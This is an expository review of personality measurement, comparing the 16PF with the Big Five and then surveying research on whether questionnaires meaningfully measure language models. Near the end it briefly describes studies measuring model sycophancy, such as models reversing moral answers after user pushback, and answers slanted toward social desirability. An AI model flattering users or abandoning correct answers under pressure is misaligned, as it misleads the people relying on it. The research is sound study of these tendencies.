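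The 16PF spreads agreeableness across several traits. Going by the definitions of the NEO's six agreeableness facets, trust is the opposite of Vigilance and compliance is the opposite of Dominance. Altruism is close to Warmth, straightforwardness to low Privateness, and tender-mindedness to Sensitivity. Those five primaries belong to four different global factors, and the sixth facet, modesty, has no clear counterpart. Consistent with this, an older study by Goldberg and colleagues compared the 16PF scores of 82 fraternity members with Big Five ratings by their close associates and found that none of the sixteen scales correlated significantly with rated agreeableness. The sample was too small to rule out weak relationships, and the study used an early edition of the test.

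Dominance is the reverse case, a single scale in the 16PF that the Big Five spreads over several traits. Assertiveness is a facet of extraversion, refusing to give way is low agreeableness, and the drive to achieve belongs to conscientiousness. In 1992 Willem Hofstee, Boele de Raad and Lewis Goldberg classified adjectives by the two factors on which each loaded most strongly. They placed "dominant" and "forceful" under extraversion, with low agreeableness second. A reader can get a person's dominance score directly from the 16PF but has to infer how dominant they are from the five broad scores.

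Reasoning belongs to none of the global factors because it is an ability. Openness is the nearest Big Five trait, but it covers interest in ideas, and someone who loves philosophy may still reason badly. Without Reasoning, the 16PF has fifteen personality traits to compare with the Big Five's five.

### Two people with the same extraversion

Suppose that Ana and Ben have these scores on the 16PF's ten-point scale:

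| Primary factor | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 2 | 9 |
| Social Boldness | 9 | 2 |
| Liveliness | 5 | 5 |
| Privateness | 6 | 6 |
| Self-Reliance | 6 | 6 |

We weight the five primaries equally to keep the arithmetic simple. Privateness and Self-Reliance lower extraversion, so we reverse them by subtracting each score from 11. Ana's average is (2 + 9 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 5.2, and Ben's is the same. Yet Ana could probably face a hostile meeting calmly and fail to notice that a colleague was upset, while Ben would notice the colleague and dread the meeting.

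A Big Five profile would still show some of this difference. Ben would probably score higher than Ana on agreeableness, because he is warm, and on neuroticism, because the NEO includes self-consciousness in that trait. The five scores would show that the two people differ, but not that they differ in warmth and boldness. The NEO's facet scores would come much closer to showing this, since they report warmth and assertiveness separately. The example therefore supports narrow traits in general, of which Cattell's are only one set.

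### What the extra detail costs

Psychologists call the choice between broad and narrow scales the bandwidth-fidelity trade-off. Bandwidth is how much a test covers, and fidelity is how precisely it measures each thing. If the number of items is fixed, more scales means fewer items for each, and shorter scales are less reliable. Alpha, a measure of reliability, is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) for a scale of *k* items with an average correlation of *r*. If a test has 160 items, sixteen scales get ten each, and with an average correlation of 0.25 their alpha is 2.5 / 3.25 = 0.77. Five scales get 32 items each, and at the same correlation their alpha is 8 / 8.75 = 0.91. This comparison overstates the advantage of broad scales, because items about a broad trait are more varied and usually correlate less. With an average correlation of 0.15, the alpha of the five scales is 4.8 / 5.65 = 0.85.

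| Design | Items per scale | Average correlation | Alpha | Typical error on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen narrow scales | 10 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| Five broad scales, similar items | 32 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.6 |
| Five broad scales, varied items | 32 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.8 |

The last column is the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of the scores (2 on the 16PF's scale) multiplied by √(1 − α). The difference between two of a person's narrow scores includes the errors of both, so its typical error is about 1.4 points. The seven-point gap between Ana's boldness and her warmth is far too big to be measurement error, but a gap of one or two points would mean little.

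The loss of reliability is moderate, and the published figures for the 16PF (an average alpha of about 0.76) are almost exactly what the formula gives for ten-item scales. A higher alpha also does not always improve prediction. For example, if ten items each correlate at 0.10 with some outcome and at 0.25 with one another, their total correlates with the outcome at 0.18. Lowering the correlations between items to 0.15 reduces alpha from 0.77 to 0.64 but raises the total's correlation with the outcome to 0.21, because the items repeat each other less. *Enhancing Predictive Power by Unamalgamating Multi-item Scales* makes the same point from the standard equations, and adds that high correlations between items can help when researchers use the items as separate predictors.

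### Do narrow traits predict behaviour better?

Combining two narrow traits into one broad score can improve or worsen a prediction. Suppose orderliness and ambition correlate at 0.4. If each correlates at 0.2 with some outcome, their sum correlates with it at 0.24, which is better than either alone. But if ambition correlates with the outcome at 0.3 and orderliness at −0.1, their sum correlates with it at only 0.12, so the broad score is a worse predictor than ambition alone.

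In 1996, Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran argued that broad traits are the natural predictors of overall job performance, because it is a mixture of many behaviours, and that narrow traits matter mainly for what they have in common. In earlier work with Frank Schmidt, they had claimed that an even broader trait, "integrity", which combines three of the Big Five, was the main personality influence on job performance. Judge and colleagues (2013) raised the opposite possibility, that weak relationships between the broad traits and job performance conceal stronger ones at the facet level. Their meta-analysis of 410 samples supported measuring facets.

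In the comparison most directly relevant to Cattell's number, Brian Mershon and Richard Gorsuch tested in 1988 how well six and sixteen factors predicted real-life outcomes in 16 data sets. Sixteen factors predicted significantly better in 88% of the data sets and doubled the share of the variation explained, even after a correction for the number of predictors.

Paunonen made a similar comparison between narrow traits and the Big Five. In his first study, 96 students who shared university dormitory rooms in pairs completed 21 narrow scales from the Personality Research Form and a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. He chose 13 outcomes that did not simply restate the traits, as a tidy bedroom would restate orderliness. They included grades, smoking, traffic violations, the number of dates per month, and the roommate's rating of the student's honesty and popularity. In this study and a second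 one, adding the narrow traits to the Big Five generally improved predictions much more than adding the Big Five to the narrow traits.

Paunonen and Ashton (2001), in *Big five factors and facets and the prediction of behavior*, compared how well the five traits and their facets predicted 40 behaviours. The facets predicted noticeably better, even when the researchers used no more facets than broad traits, which is a fairer test than using four times as many. The result still depends on how the researchers choose the facets. If they choose the best five from a large pool after seeing the results, some of the facets' advantage will be due to chance.

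### Correcting for the number of predictors

Adding predictors to a regression (a formula that predicts an outcome from several scores) never worsens its fit to the sample it was built on, even if the new predictors are noise. Fit is usually measured by R², the share of the differences in the outcome that the predictors account for. With *n* people and *p* useless predictors, R² will be about *p* / (*n* − 1) on average. In a sample of 96, like Paunonen's, five scales of noise would appear to explain 5% of the differences, and 21 would appear to explain 22%. To allow for this, Paunonen adjusted his significance tests so that both sets of scales had the same chance of a false positive.

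A stricter remedy is cross-validation, in which researchers fit the formula to some of the people and test it on the rest. In a small example, Goldberg and colleagues predicted ratings of extraversion from the 16PF scales, adding the most useful remaining scale at each step. They then split the sample in two, fitted the formula to one half and tested it on the other.

| Number of 16PF scales | Correlation in the sample used to fit the formula | Average correlation in the half not used |
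|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The fit improved with each added scale, but the fourth made predictions for new people worse. This pattern is common, though with only 41 people in each half, the exact point where predictions start to get worse is not very reliable.

Saucier, Iurino and Thalmayer (2020), in *Comparing predictive validity in a community sample*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They used 21 sets of personality scales to predict 12 outcomes in adults from Oregon, including health habits, smoking, depression, life satisfaction and fears. Most of the analyses had between about 370 and 700 people. They corrected for the number of predictors in two ways. The first, adjusted R², uses a formula to remove the expected contribution of noise. For the second, five-fold cross-validation, they divided the sample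 into five parts, fitted the regression to four of them, predicted the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part.

The table averages their published results for seven of the sets. The percentages are what each set explained beyond age and gender.

| Questionnaire | Scales | Items | Adjusted R² | Cross-validated R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Aspect Scales | 10 | 98 | 12% | 10% |
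| Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire | 12 | 276 | 17% | 15% |
| 16PF | 16 | 185 | 14% | 11% |
| IPIP scales for twenty adjective factors | 20 | 80 | 15% | 11% |
| HEXACO inventory | 24 | 192 | 15% | 12% |
| NEO-PI-R facets | 30 | 240 | 15% | 11% |
| Integrative Personality Questionnaire | 65 | 258 | 23% | 12% |

The averages leave out body-mass index because some of the adjective lists included "slender" or "chubby". One such list explained 43% of the differences in body-mass index after cross-validation, compared with 1% for the NEO facets and none for the 16PF. In general, narrow predictors can seem powerful because they nearly restate the outcome.

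The 65-scale questionnaire has by far the highest adjusted R² but loses nearly all of its lead under cross-validation. Across all 21 sets, the number of scales correlated at 0.24 with adjusted R² and at −0.04 with the cross-validated figure. The 16PF and the NEO facets predicted about equally well, so Cattell's particular sixteen traits had no advantage over the Big Five's thirty facets. But the five broad NEO scores, calculated from the same 240 items as the facets, were among the weakest predictors. Saucier and colleagues concluded that a dozen or two well-chosen traits with little overlap predict well, and that forcing them into a few broad groups doesn't help.

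Two features of the study may have affected the ranking. The researchers had developed three of the questionnaires in the table (the aspect scales, the IPIP scales and the 65-scale test) partly or wholly with data from the same participants, which may make those questionnaires look better than they are. Most of the outcomes concerned physical and mental health, which may have favoured the Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire.

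*The Comparative Validity of 11 Modern Personality Inventories*, a 2007 study of about 700 adults from the same Oregon sample, also found that most inventories did about equally well on average. Using more than five predictors per outcome improved the correlations by about 0.01 or less. The five predictors were the most useful scales for each outcome and changed from one outcome to the next, so this result doesn't show that five fixed traits are enough. A large set of narrow traits can be valuable even if any one prediction needs only a few of them.

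The two corrections disagree because they answer different questions. Adjusted R² estimates how much the scales could explain with the best possible weights. Cross-validation estimates how much they explain for new people with weights worked out from the sample at hand, and with 65 scales and 400 people those weights are poor. More data should therefore help the narrow traits, and there is good evidence that it does. In 2018 Anne Seeboth and René Mõttus predicted 40 outcomes for 8,719 British adults, either from five trait scores or from the 50 separate questionnaire items behind them. They tested every formula on people they had not used to fit it. The single items, which Mõttus and others treat as markers of very narrow traits called nuances, explained about 30% more of the variation on average than the five traits did. (That is a relative gain, so 10% would become 13%.)

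The doubling that Mershon and Gorsuch reported is probably too optimistic, since they relied on a formula instead of checking the result on new people. Extra predictors explain some of the advantage of narrow traits, but not all of it. Broad scores discard information that predicts behaviour, though researchers need large samples to use that information well.

### The Big Five at finer levels

Comparing five traits with sixteen confuses the choice of framework with the choice of how finely to divide it. Anyone who wants more detail can use narrower scales within the Big Five. The table shows how different questionnaires divide extraversion.

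| Level | Number of traits | Parts of extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five traits | 5 | Not divided |
| Big Five aspects | 10 | Enthusiasm, assertiveness |
| BFI-2 facets | 15 | Sociability, assertiveness, energy level |
| 16PF primary factors | 16 | Warmth, Liveliness, Social Boldness, low Privateness, low Self-Reliance |
| NEO-PI-R facets | 30 | Warmth, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity, excitement-seeking, positive emotions |

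In a 2007 paper, Colin DeYoung, Lena Quilty and Jordan Peterson factor-analysed 15 facet scales for each Big Five trait and found two factors within each, which gave the ten aspects. Agreeableness divides into compassion and politeness, which separates people who care about others from people who only avoid offending them. The BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire that Christopher Soto and Oliver John published in 2017, has three facets per trait with four items each. Four items with an average correlation of 0.25 would give an alpha of only 0.57, so facets this short need very similar items.

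The BFI-2 is the natural comparison for the 16PF because it has fifteen facets, and the 16PF has fifteen personality traits once we leave out Reasoning. A study that finds sixteen traits more informative than five has compared a detailed description with a coarse one, and it would probably have found much the same with fifteen BFI-2 facets. To show that Cattell's traits are better, researchers would have to compare them with Big Five facets at a similar level of detail and with a similar number of items. The Oregon results come closest to that comparison, and the two frameworks tied in them.

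The choice of framework still has some consequences. Big Five facets are grouped under agreed headings, and researchers can add up the facets and compare the totals with a large body of earlier work. The 16PF measures Dominance and Social Boldness directly, while the NEO measures modesty and altruism. Neither set of narrow traits is final. Costa and McCrae admitted that their choice of six facets per trait was somewhat arbitrary, and in 1999 Gerard Saucier and Fritz Ostendorf found 18 subdivisions of the Big Five in English and German adjectives.

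### What both lists leave out

Honesty-Humility, the sixth factor in the HEXACO model, is the best-documented gap. The NEO covers part of it with the straightforwardness and modesty facets of agreeableness, and the 16PF covers less. Privateness contrasts shrewd people with forthright ones, but a discreet person may be honest, and Rule-Consciousness concerns obeying rules, which people also do for fear of being caught. Saucier and colleagues found that, after cross-validation, the HEXACO inventory accounted for 8% of the differences in self-reported psychopathy, the NEO facets for 6% and the 16PF for 2%. These are small figures for a single outcome, but their order is what we would expect from the gap.

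Some evidence comes from records as well as questionnaires. *Comparative validity of brief to medium-length Big Five and Big Six personality questionnaires* reports on 227 students whose transcripts and conduct records the researchers collected six to nine months after the tests. Six-factor questionnaires predicted these outcomes better than some of the Big Five ones did, but were no better at predicting the students' text messaging or Facebook profiles. Longer versions of the tests predicted little better than short ones.

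Both frameworks also have narrower gaps. Saucier and colleagues estimate that five or so broad factors capture only about a quarter of the variation in how people describe themselves and others with adjectives, and that a dozen more factors would add 10 to 15 percentage points. Their list of twenty adjective factors includes thrift, prejudice and cunning, none of which has a scale of its own in either framework. Humour appeared as a separate factor when they analysed a wider set of words. Neither framework was designed to cover values, occupational interests, passing moods, or behaviour peculiar to AI systems, such as inventing a source.

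## Do language models' answers show the structure these tests assume?

Language models have learned which traits tend to go together in people, but there is little evidence that models differ from one another along the Big Five dimensions. Researchers often take evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second. A novelist may know that anxious people are often irritable, and write convincing characters of every type, without revealing much about the novelist's own temperament. Similarly, a model's predictions about trait words can follow the human pattern closely even if its own questionnaire scores mean very little.

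### What models have learned about human traits

Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, looked for the Big Five in the probabilities that models assign to trait words. They gave a model 208 personal stories, one at a time, asked for one adjective to describe each story's author, and recorded the log-probability of each of 100 adjectives that Goldberg had selected as markers of the Big Five. Some adjectives are more likely than others regardless of the author ("introverted" is far more common than "unenvious"), so they subtracted each adjective's average. They then used singular value decomposition, which is related to factor analysis, to find the dimensions that account for most of the variation.

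The first five dimensions accounted for 74.3% of the variation, with a clear drop after the fifth, and the researchers could pair each dimension with one Big Five trait. The sign of a story's score on the first dimension correctly predicted the author's extraversion 90% of the time. The weakest match, for neuroticism, was correct 73% of the time.

However, the design made five dimensions likely. GPT-4 had written the stories to instructions that set each of the Big Five high or low, and Goldberg had chosen the adjectives to mark the same five traits. The dimensions also did not fully match their labels. "Careless" had the highest loading on the extraversion dimension. The ten highest loadings on the openness dimension belonged to words such as "anxious", "withdrawn" and "distrustful", although "creative" and "imaginative" appeared at the other end. The study shows that models can recognise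 the Big Five in a text, but not that they would arrive at five traits unaided.

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, started from a much wider set of traits. Their human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". For every pair of traits, the researchers calculated how closely the characters' ratings on one followed their ratings on the other. They then compared the same pairs using the internal activations of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. To find the model's direction for a trait such as joyful versus miserable, they had the model respond to the same scenarios as a joyful character and as a miserable one, then subtracted the average activations for one character from those for the other. They treated two traits as close in the model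 if their directions were similar.

Across 385 traits, which make 73,920 pairs, the human and model tables correlated at 0.77. Synonyms explain only a little of this, since the correlation was still 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs within clusters of near-synonyms. The prompts also named famous characters, so the model may have used what it had read about them. Leaving out the names in a comparison on 220 traits reduced the correlation from 0.775 to 0.635, which is still substantial. The directions also worked to some extent on new text. When the researchers applied them to quoted dialogue from 256 other characters, the resulting profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings. One error was that Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious and disciplined.

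The model's traits formed two main dimensions, though, rather than five. The largest, with 37% of the variation, ran from knowledgeable and diligent to ignorant and lazy, and the second, with 22%, from friendly and forgiving to unfriendly and vengeful. No other dimension reached 10%. Research on how people form impressions of others has found these two dimensions, competence and warmth, since the 1960s. The result comes from one small model and concerns impressions of characters, so it is evidence about what the model has learned from human writing, not about the model's own character.

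The general factor of personality is an even simpler summary, a single dimension from socially undesirable traits to desirable ones. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) used language models to look for it in three sets of trait words from classic lexical studies. The paper found the factor, which correlated at 0.86 with the general factor in human data that Saucier and Goldberg published in 1997.

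Findings of five, two and one dimensions do not necessarily contradict each other because, as in the human studies, the number depends on which words are included and how many dimensions the analyst keeps. Geng and colleagues' two dimensions each have an attractive end and an unattractive one, so a single dimension of desirability roughly summarises them. On a questionnaire, a model that has learned which words are flattering could answer every scale on that basis.

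### Scores from the characters a model plays

The main evidence that personality tests can work on models comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, who had 18 models each answer in the role of many different characters. They gave each test in 1,250 versions, combining 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the answer options. Flan-PaLM 62B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, gave very consistent answers, with average reliability in the mid to high 0.90s. PaLM 62B, a model of the same size without that training, was less reliable, with Cronbach's alphas between −0.55 and 0.67.

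The researchers also checked convergent and discriminant validity by comparing two Big Five questionnaires. The last column below is calculated from their published averages, ignoring the sign of the correlations.

| Model | Same trait, two questionnaires | Different traits, two questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.56 |
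| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.29 |

In the better models, the scores also related to other questionnaires as human scores do. For example, characters who scored high on agreeableness reported less aggression, and those high on openness rated themselves as more creative. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, claims only that scores are reliable and valid for some models under specific prompting configurations.

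The correlations in the table's first column are impressive, but those in the second are less so. Serapio-García and colleagues wanted an average gap of at least 0.40 between the two kinds of correlation, and only five of the 18 models reached it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on the different questionnaires clearly agreed, but a correlation of 0.56 between supposedly different traits suggests that much of what the questionnaires measured was common to all five. The researchers also explored whether the answers formed five factors, but they did not make this one of their tests of validity.

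Even if these scores were perfectly valid, they would describe the character in the prompt rather than the model's default behaviour.

### How answers go wrong

"I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" are both neuroticism items, keyed in opposite directions. If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both, it has described itself as worried and calm at once. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use such pairs to separate a trait from a response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the item says. Let *F* be the average answer to the positive items and *R* the average answer to the reverse-keyed ones, before any reversal. On a five-point scale,

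trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*) / 2

bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − 3

The model that answers 4 to both items gets a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. A real worrier who answers 5 and 1 gets a trait score of 5 and a bias of 0.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found this kind of agreement in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on the 50-item IPIP form. Their index, which is twice the bias in the formula above, averages about zero in people. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for the other two. Compared with a sample of just over a million people, 1.5 is extremely unusual, while GPT-4's score is high but not abnormal, above 89% of people's. Meyer and colleagues found the opposite problem in some models, which lean towards the low end of the scale.

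Socially desirable answers are harder to detect. Suppose a model answers 1 to "I worry about things" and 5 to "I keep my cool". The two answers are consistent, so they show no bias towards agreeing, and the neuroticism score is 1. But if the model is choosing whichever answer makes the better impression, it will also come out as kind, organised and curious, and all five scores will reflect the same habit. Reverse-keyed items don't detect this. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer as 1,000 real participants in a British survey, described by age, occupation, income and similar details. The answers leaned towards the desirable end of all five traits.

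The answer options can also affect a model's answer more than the item does. If a researcher reverses the scale for "I am the life of the party", so that 1 means "very accurate", a model that responds to the meaning should change its answer from 2 to 4, but one that favours the number 2 will answer 2 again, which now means the opposite. Tests of behaviour have the same problem. In a choice between two lotteries, a model that always picks option B will seem to prefer risk whenever B is the risky lottery. Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the options for a whole questionnaire left the overall pattern of bias in place. They suggest reversing them for half of the items, but have not tested this.

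Wording and question order are further sources of error. A person would probably give similar ratings to "I am the life of the party" and "I liven up any gathering", but a model may not. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) gave 25 open models each questionnaire in 250 random orders, and also used 100 rewordings of each question. Reordering alone could shift the scores considerably. Larger models' scores varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Rewording the questions increased the variation further in the four models above 50 billion parameters.

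Two plausible remedies did not make the answers more stable. Having models reason step by step before answering usually made their answers more variable, apparently because a model gave a different justification each time. Tosato and colleagues also rewrote items that only suit people, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. Answers to the new items were about as unstable as those to the old ones, which suggests that irrelevant human content is not the main cause of the instability.

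The Big Five questionnaire in this study has at least eight items per trait. If the errors were independent, averaging eight items would reduce a standard deviation of 0.3 on a single item to about 0.1 for the trait score. Whether an error of that size matters depends on how far apart the models' trait scores are.

### High reliability with the wrong structure

A high alpha doesn't show whether the items on a scale also correlate with the items on every other scale. The table uses two hypothetical scales, one for extraversion and one for conscientiousness, each with five positively keyed items. In the first row, respondents differ on two nearly separate traits. In the second, they differ only in how readily they agree with the items.

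| Source of the differences | Correlation between items on the same scale | Correlation between items on different scales | Alpha of each scale | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two traits | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Readiness to agree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Alpha is 0.83 in both rows because its formula uses only the correlations within a scale (5 × 0.5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)). In the second row, however, the two scores correlate as highly as their reliability allows, and a factor analysis would find one factor instead of two.

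Sühr and colleagues found something similar in real answers. They had three models answer the 60-item BFI-2 as 100 different characters, then ran a confirmatory factor analysis. In this method, the analyst specifies in advance which items belong to which factor, then checks how well that arrangement reproduces the correlations between items. One measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), for which 0.95 or more is conventionally good. The table shows their results when each model could see its earlier answers.

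| Respondents | Average alpha | CFI for the five factors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, as 100 characters | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5, as 100 characters | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4, as 100 characters | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Llama 2's answers were more consistent than people's but fitted the five factors far worse. An analysis that let the items group freely also failed to separate the five traits cleanly in any of the models.

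The human answers also miss the 0.95 standard, and the human CFI comes from a different Big Five questionnaire, so the comparison is less one-sided than it first appears. Personality questionnaires often do badly on this test. Human answers to the BFI-2 come close to an acceptable fit once the analysis includes three facets per trait and allows for a tendency to agree with everything. The same calculation failed to reach a solution with the models' answers. A sample of 100 is also small for 60 items, which tends to lower the fit. The formal test of measurement invariance compares loadings between groups and requires the structure to fit each group first. Sühr and colleagues did not reach that test because the structure did not fit the models' answers.

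Petrov and colleagues, who include the lead researcher of the study most favourable to these tests, found mixed results. When GPT-4 answered as 150 characters with bland biographies, most of its results resembled human ones, but its five traits correlated with each other far more than people's do. When it answered from descriptions of real survey participants, only four of its 13 scales reached an alpha of 0.70. The five-factor analysis of those answers failed, probably because the factors overlapped too much.

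Adding a sixth factor does not solve the problem. In *Cognitive phantoms in large language models through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2025) compared people with three models on two questionnaires, one measuring the six HEXACO traits. They concluded that the tests do not measure similar traits in models, and that such traits may not exist in models. The second conclusion goes further than the first, since a questionnaire can fail to detect a trait that exists.

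### Do models differ from one another on the Big Five?

To show whether Claude is more extraverted than Gemini, a study has to count each model as one respondent, which studies of characters don't do. Zierahn and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, *Personality Without Persons?*, with 244 models. They asked whether Big Five items suit language models, whether the scores capture differences between models, and whether the answers group into the same five factors as human answers.

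Researchers assessed five Big Five inventories and found that the original items were not suitable for models, although adapted versions could be. They gave the best inventory to all 244 models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. If the scores had an overall standard deviation of 1 point, the models' averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.17, so small errors from question order and wording could easily change which of two models looks more extraverted. The five factors also failed to appear. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, so any two of them shared about 85% of their variation or more.

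Social desirability could plausibly explain the merger. It is the most general dimension along which trait words vary, and the same study found that alignment training moves scores towards the desirable end. Some models have had more of this training than others, so they would differ mainly in how good an impression their answers make. There is also a statistical problem, because factor analysis needs respondents who differ, and these models hardly did. The 244 models also come from 49 families, so they are not 244 independent cases.

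The 3% figure is a reason not to rank models by their Big Five scores, but it doesn't show that models lack dispositions. If every chatbot were equally polite, differences between chatbots would explain none of the variation in politeness, even though they were all polite.

Meyer and colleagues tested whether language models differ in personality traits or mainly in response bias. They compared 56 models with 20,993 people on the 300-item Big Five questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues had used. If respondents differ in neuroticism, those who agree more with "I worry about things" should agree less with "I keep my cool", so average answers to the positive and reverse-keyed items should correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in response bias, the correlation should be positive.

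| Trait | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | 0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 0.68 |

For a correlation of *ρ*, bias accounts for a share (1 + *ρ*) / 2 of the differences, which is 81% to 90% for the models and 9% to 16% for people. Five of the models answered every item with the same number, but the correlations remained positive without them. Models sometimes mishandle negatives such as "I don't talk a lot", so the researchers also left out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, which changed the correlations by at most 0.08.

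They then extended the analysis to 29 scales and tasks, including tests of risk-taking. The models' answers looked consistent only on tests whose items were nearly all keyed in the same direction. Alpha on those tests was between 0.85 and 0.96, while on tests with a balance of forward- and reverse-keyed items, the correlations between items averaged about zero. Across the 29 tests, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the consistency of the models' answers, compared with −0.41 for people.

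The same questionnaire was highly reliable in Serapio-García and colleagues' study but dominated by bias here, probably because the first study compared characters played by the same model and the second compared different models. A model's bias is probably much the same for every character it plays, so it largely cancels out when we compare the characters, leaving the differences that the prompts introduced. When we compare models without assigned characters, their biases differ and the prompts add no differences.

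More capable models may show less bias. The ten commercial models in Meyer and colleagues' sample, tested in April and May 2026, had about half the average bias of the open ones. Their bias was still well above the average person's, and ten models are too few for firm conclusions. Less bias alone would not produce five distinct traits, because models could still share the same desirable profile.

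Some studies find differences between models. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave the BFI-2 to six fairly small models and found statistically significant differences on every trait except neuroticism. This means the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but it tells us little about their size or cause. The scores also depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Higher temperatures went with higher extraversion scores and lower neuroticism scores. The prompt told the models to respond as if they were human, so the scores may describe how each model portrays a typical person.

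*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) makes a better case for profiling. Over repeated tests, it found that profiles contain stable information that helps to identify the model, though less well when the test is in another language. This is compatible with the results on bias, since Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias is also stable, especially within one type of test. A profile can therefore help to identify a model without measuring the traits it names.

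Stability is only one of the six features that psychologists expect of a personality trait, and Zierahn and colleagues concluded in *LLMs Aren't Human* that models' test answers fully meet none of them. Scores can also be reliable without predicting behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports human-like reliability (alpha) for the Big Five but correlations with behaviour of only about 0.06. Models may differ more clearly on other dimensions, such as the five factors, including verbosity, that *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) derived from models' own answers.

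### The 16PF is untested on this point

Nobody appears to have published a factor analysis of language models' answers to the 16PF or its IPIP equivalent. *SAC* measures and induces the sixteen traits but does not show whether models' answers form sixteen groups. The failures of the Big Five therefore do not support Cattell's model.

The 16PF will probably fit models' answers less well than the Big Five. Sixteen narrow traits are harder to separate than five broad ones, and studies of people have had trouble recovering the sixteen from answers to individual questions. If conscientiousness and agreeableness merge in models' answers, more closely related traits such as Apprehension and Tension are unlikely to remain distinct.

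Uneven keying could also create a false profile. A model that answers 4 to every item scores 3.4 on IPIP's Warmth scale, where most items are positively keyed, but would score 2.6 on a scale with the proportions reversed. Across sixteen scales with different proportions, a model could seem to have a distinctive character even if its answers didn't depend on the questions.

Still, narrow traits might capture differences between models that broad scores average out, and no existing result rules this out. Researchers could give the same models balanced versions of the sixteen scales and the fifteen BFI-2 facets, and see which set of traits, if either, emerges from the answers. They would need many models, because even 244 respondents is a small sample for the 163 items that *SAC* uses.

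## Do a model's test scores predict what it does?

A model's Big Five scores predict its behaviour in a particular task very poorly. Its answers to questions about one specific act are better predictors, but mostly when the model can still see those answers while it performs the task. Nobody appears to have tested whether the 16PF predicts models' behaviour better than the Big Five does.

### How well traits predict behaviour in people

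Personality scores only weakly predict any single act in people, too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by Rafal Kocielnik, Pengrui Han and colleagues, puts the usual upper limit for the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour at about 0.20. At that level, the trait accounts for 4% of the variance in behaviour. Of two people picked at random, the one with the higher trait score will show more of the behaviour about 56% of the time.

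Traits predict an average over many different acts better than they predict a single act. If 20 acts each correlate at 0.20 with extraversion and at 0.15 with one another, their average correlates with extraversion at 0.46. Tests of language models also usually average many trials, but the trials are all of one kind, such as 52 moral dilemmas in a row. Averaging them reduces random error but doesn't cover the range of situations in which a trait is supposed to appear, so 0.20 is still a reasonable benchmark for these tests.

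The Theory of Planned Behavior, which Icek Ajzen set out in 1991, uses much narrower questions than a personality test. It treats a person's intention to do something as the closest predictor of whether they will do it. The intention depends on the person's attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have. Each question specifies the act, its target, the context and the time. To predict who will go running, a researcher would ask people whether they intend to run in the park after work this week, rather than whether they are energetic. In people, intention and behaviour correlate at about 0.47, which means that intention accounts for about 22% of the variance in behaviour.

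### Big Five scores and behaviour in twelve models

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' questionnaire answers relate to their behaviour in the way research on humans would suggest. They gave the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation to 12 models with alignment training, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models also did four tasks adapted from psychology experiments.

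In a card game that measures risk-taking, the model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, after being told that a bad card would deduct points and end the game. To measure stereotyping, the researchers had it assign words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups. In the honesty task, it answered factual questions, rated its confidence, and rated it again after seeing its answer. This task measured both overconfidence and inconsistency. In the sycophancy task, it answered moral dilemmas with yes or no, then answered again after the user argued for the opposite answer.

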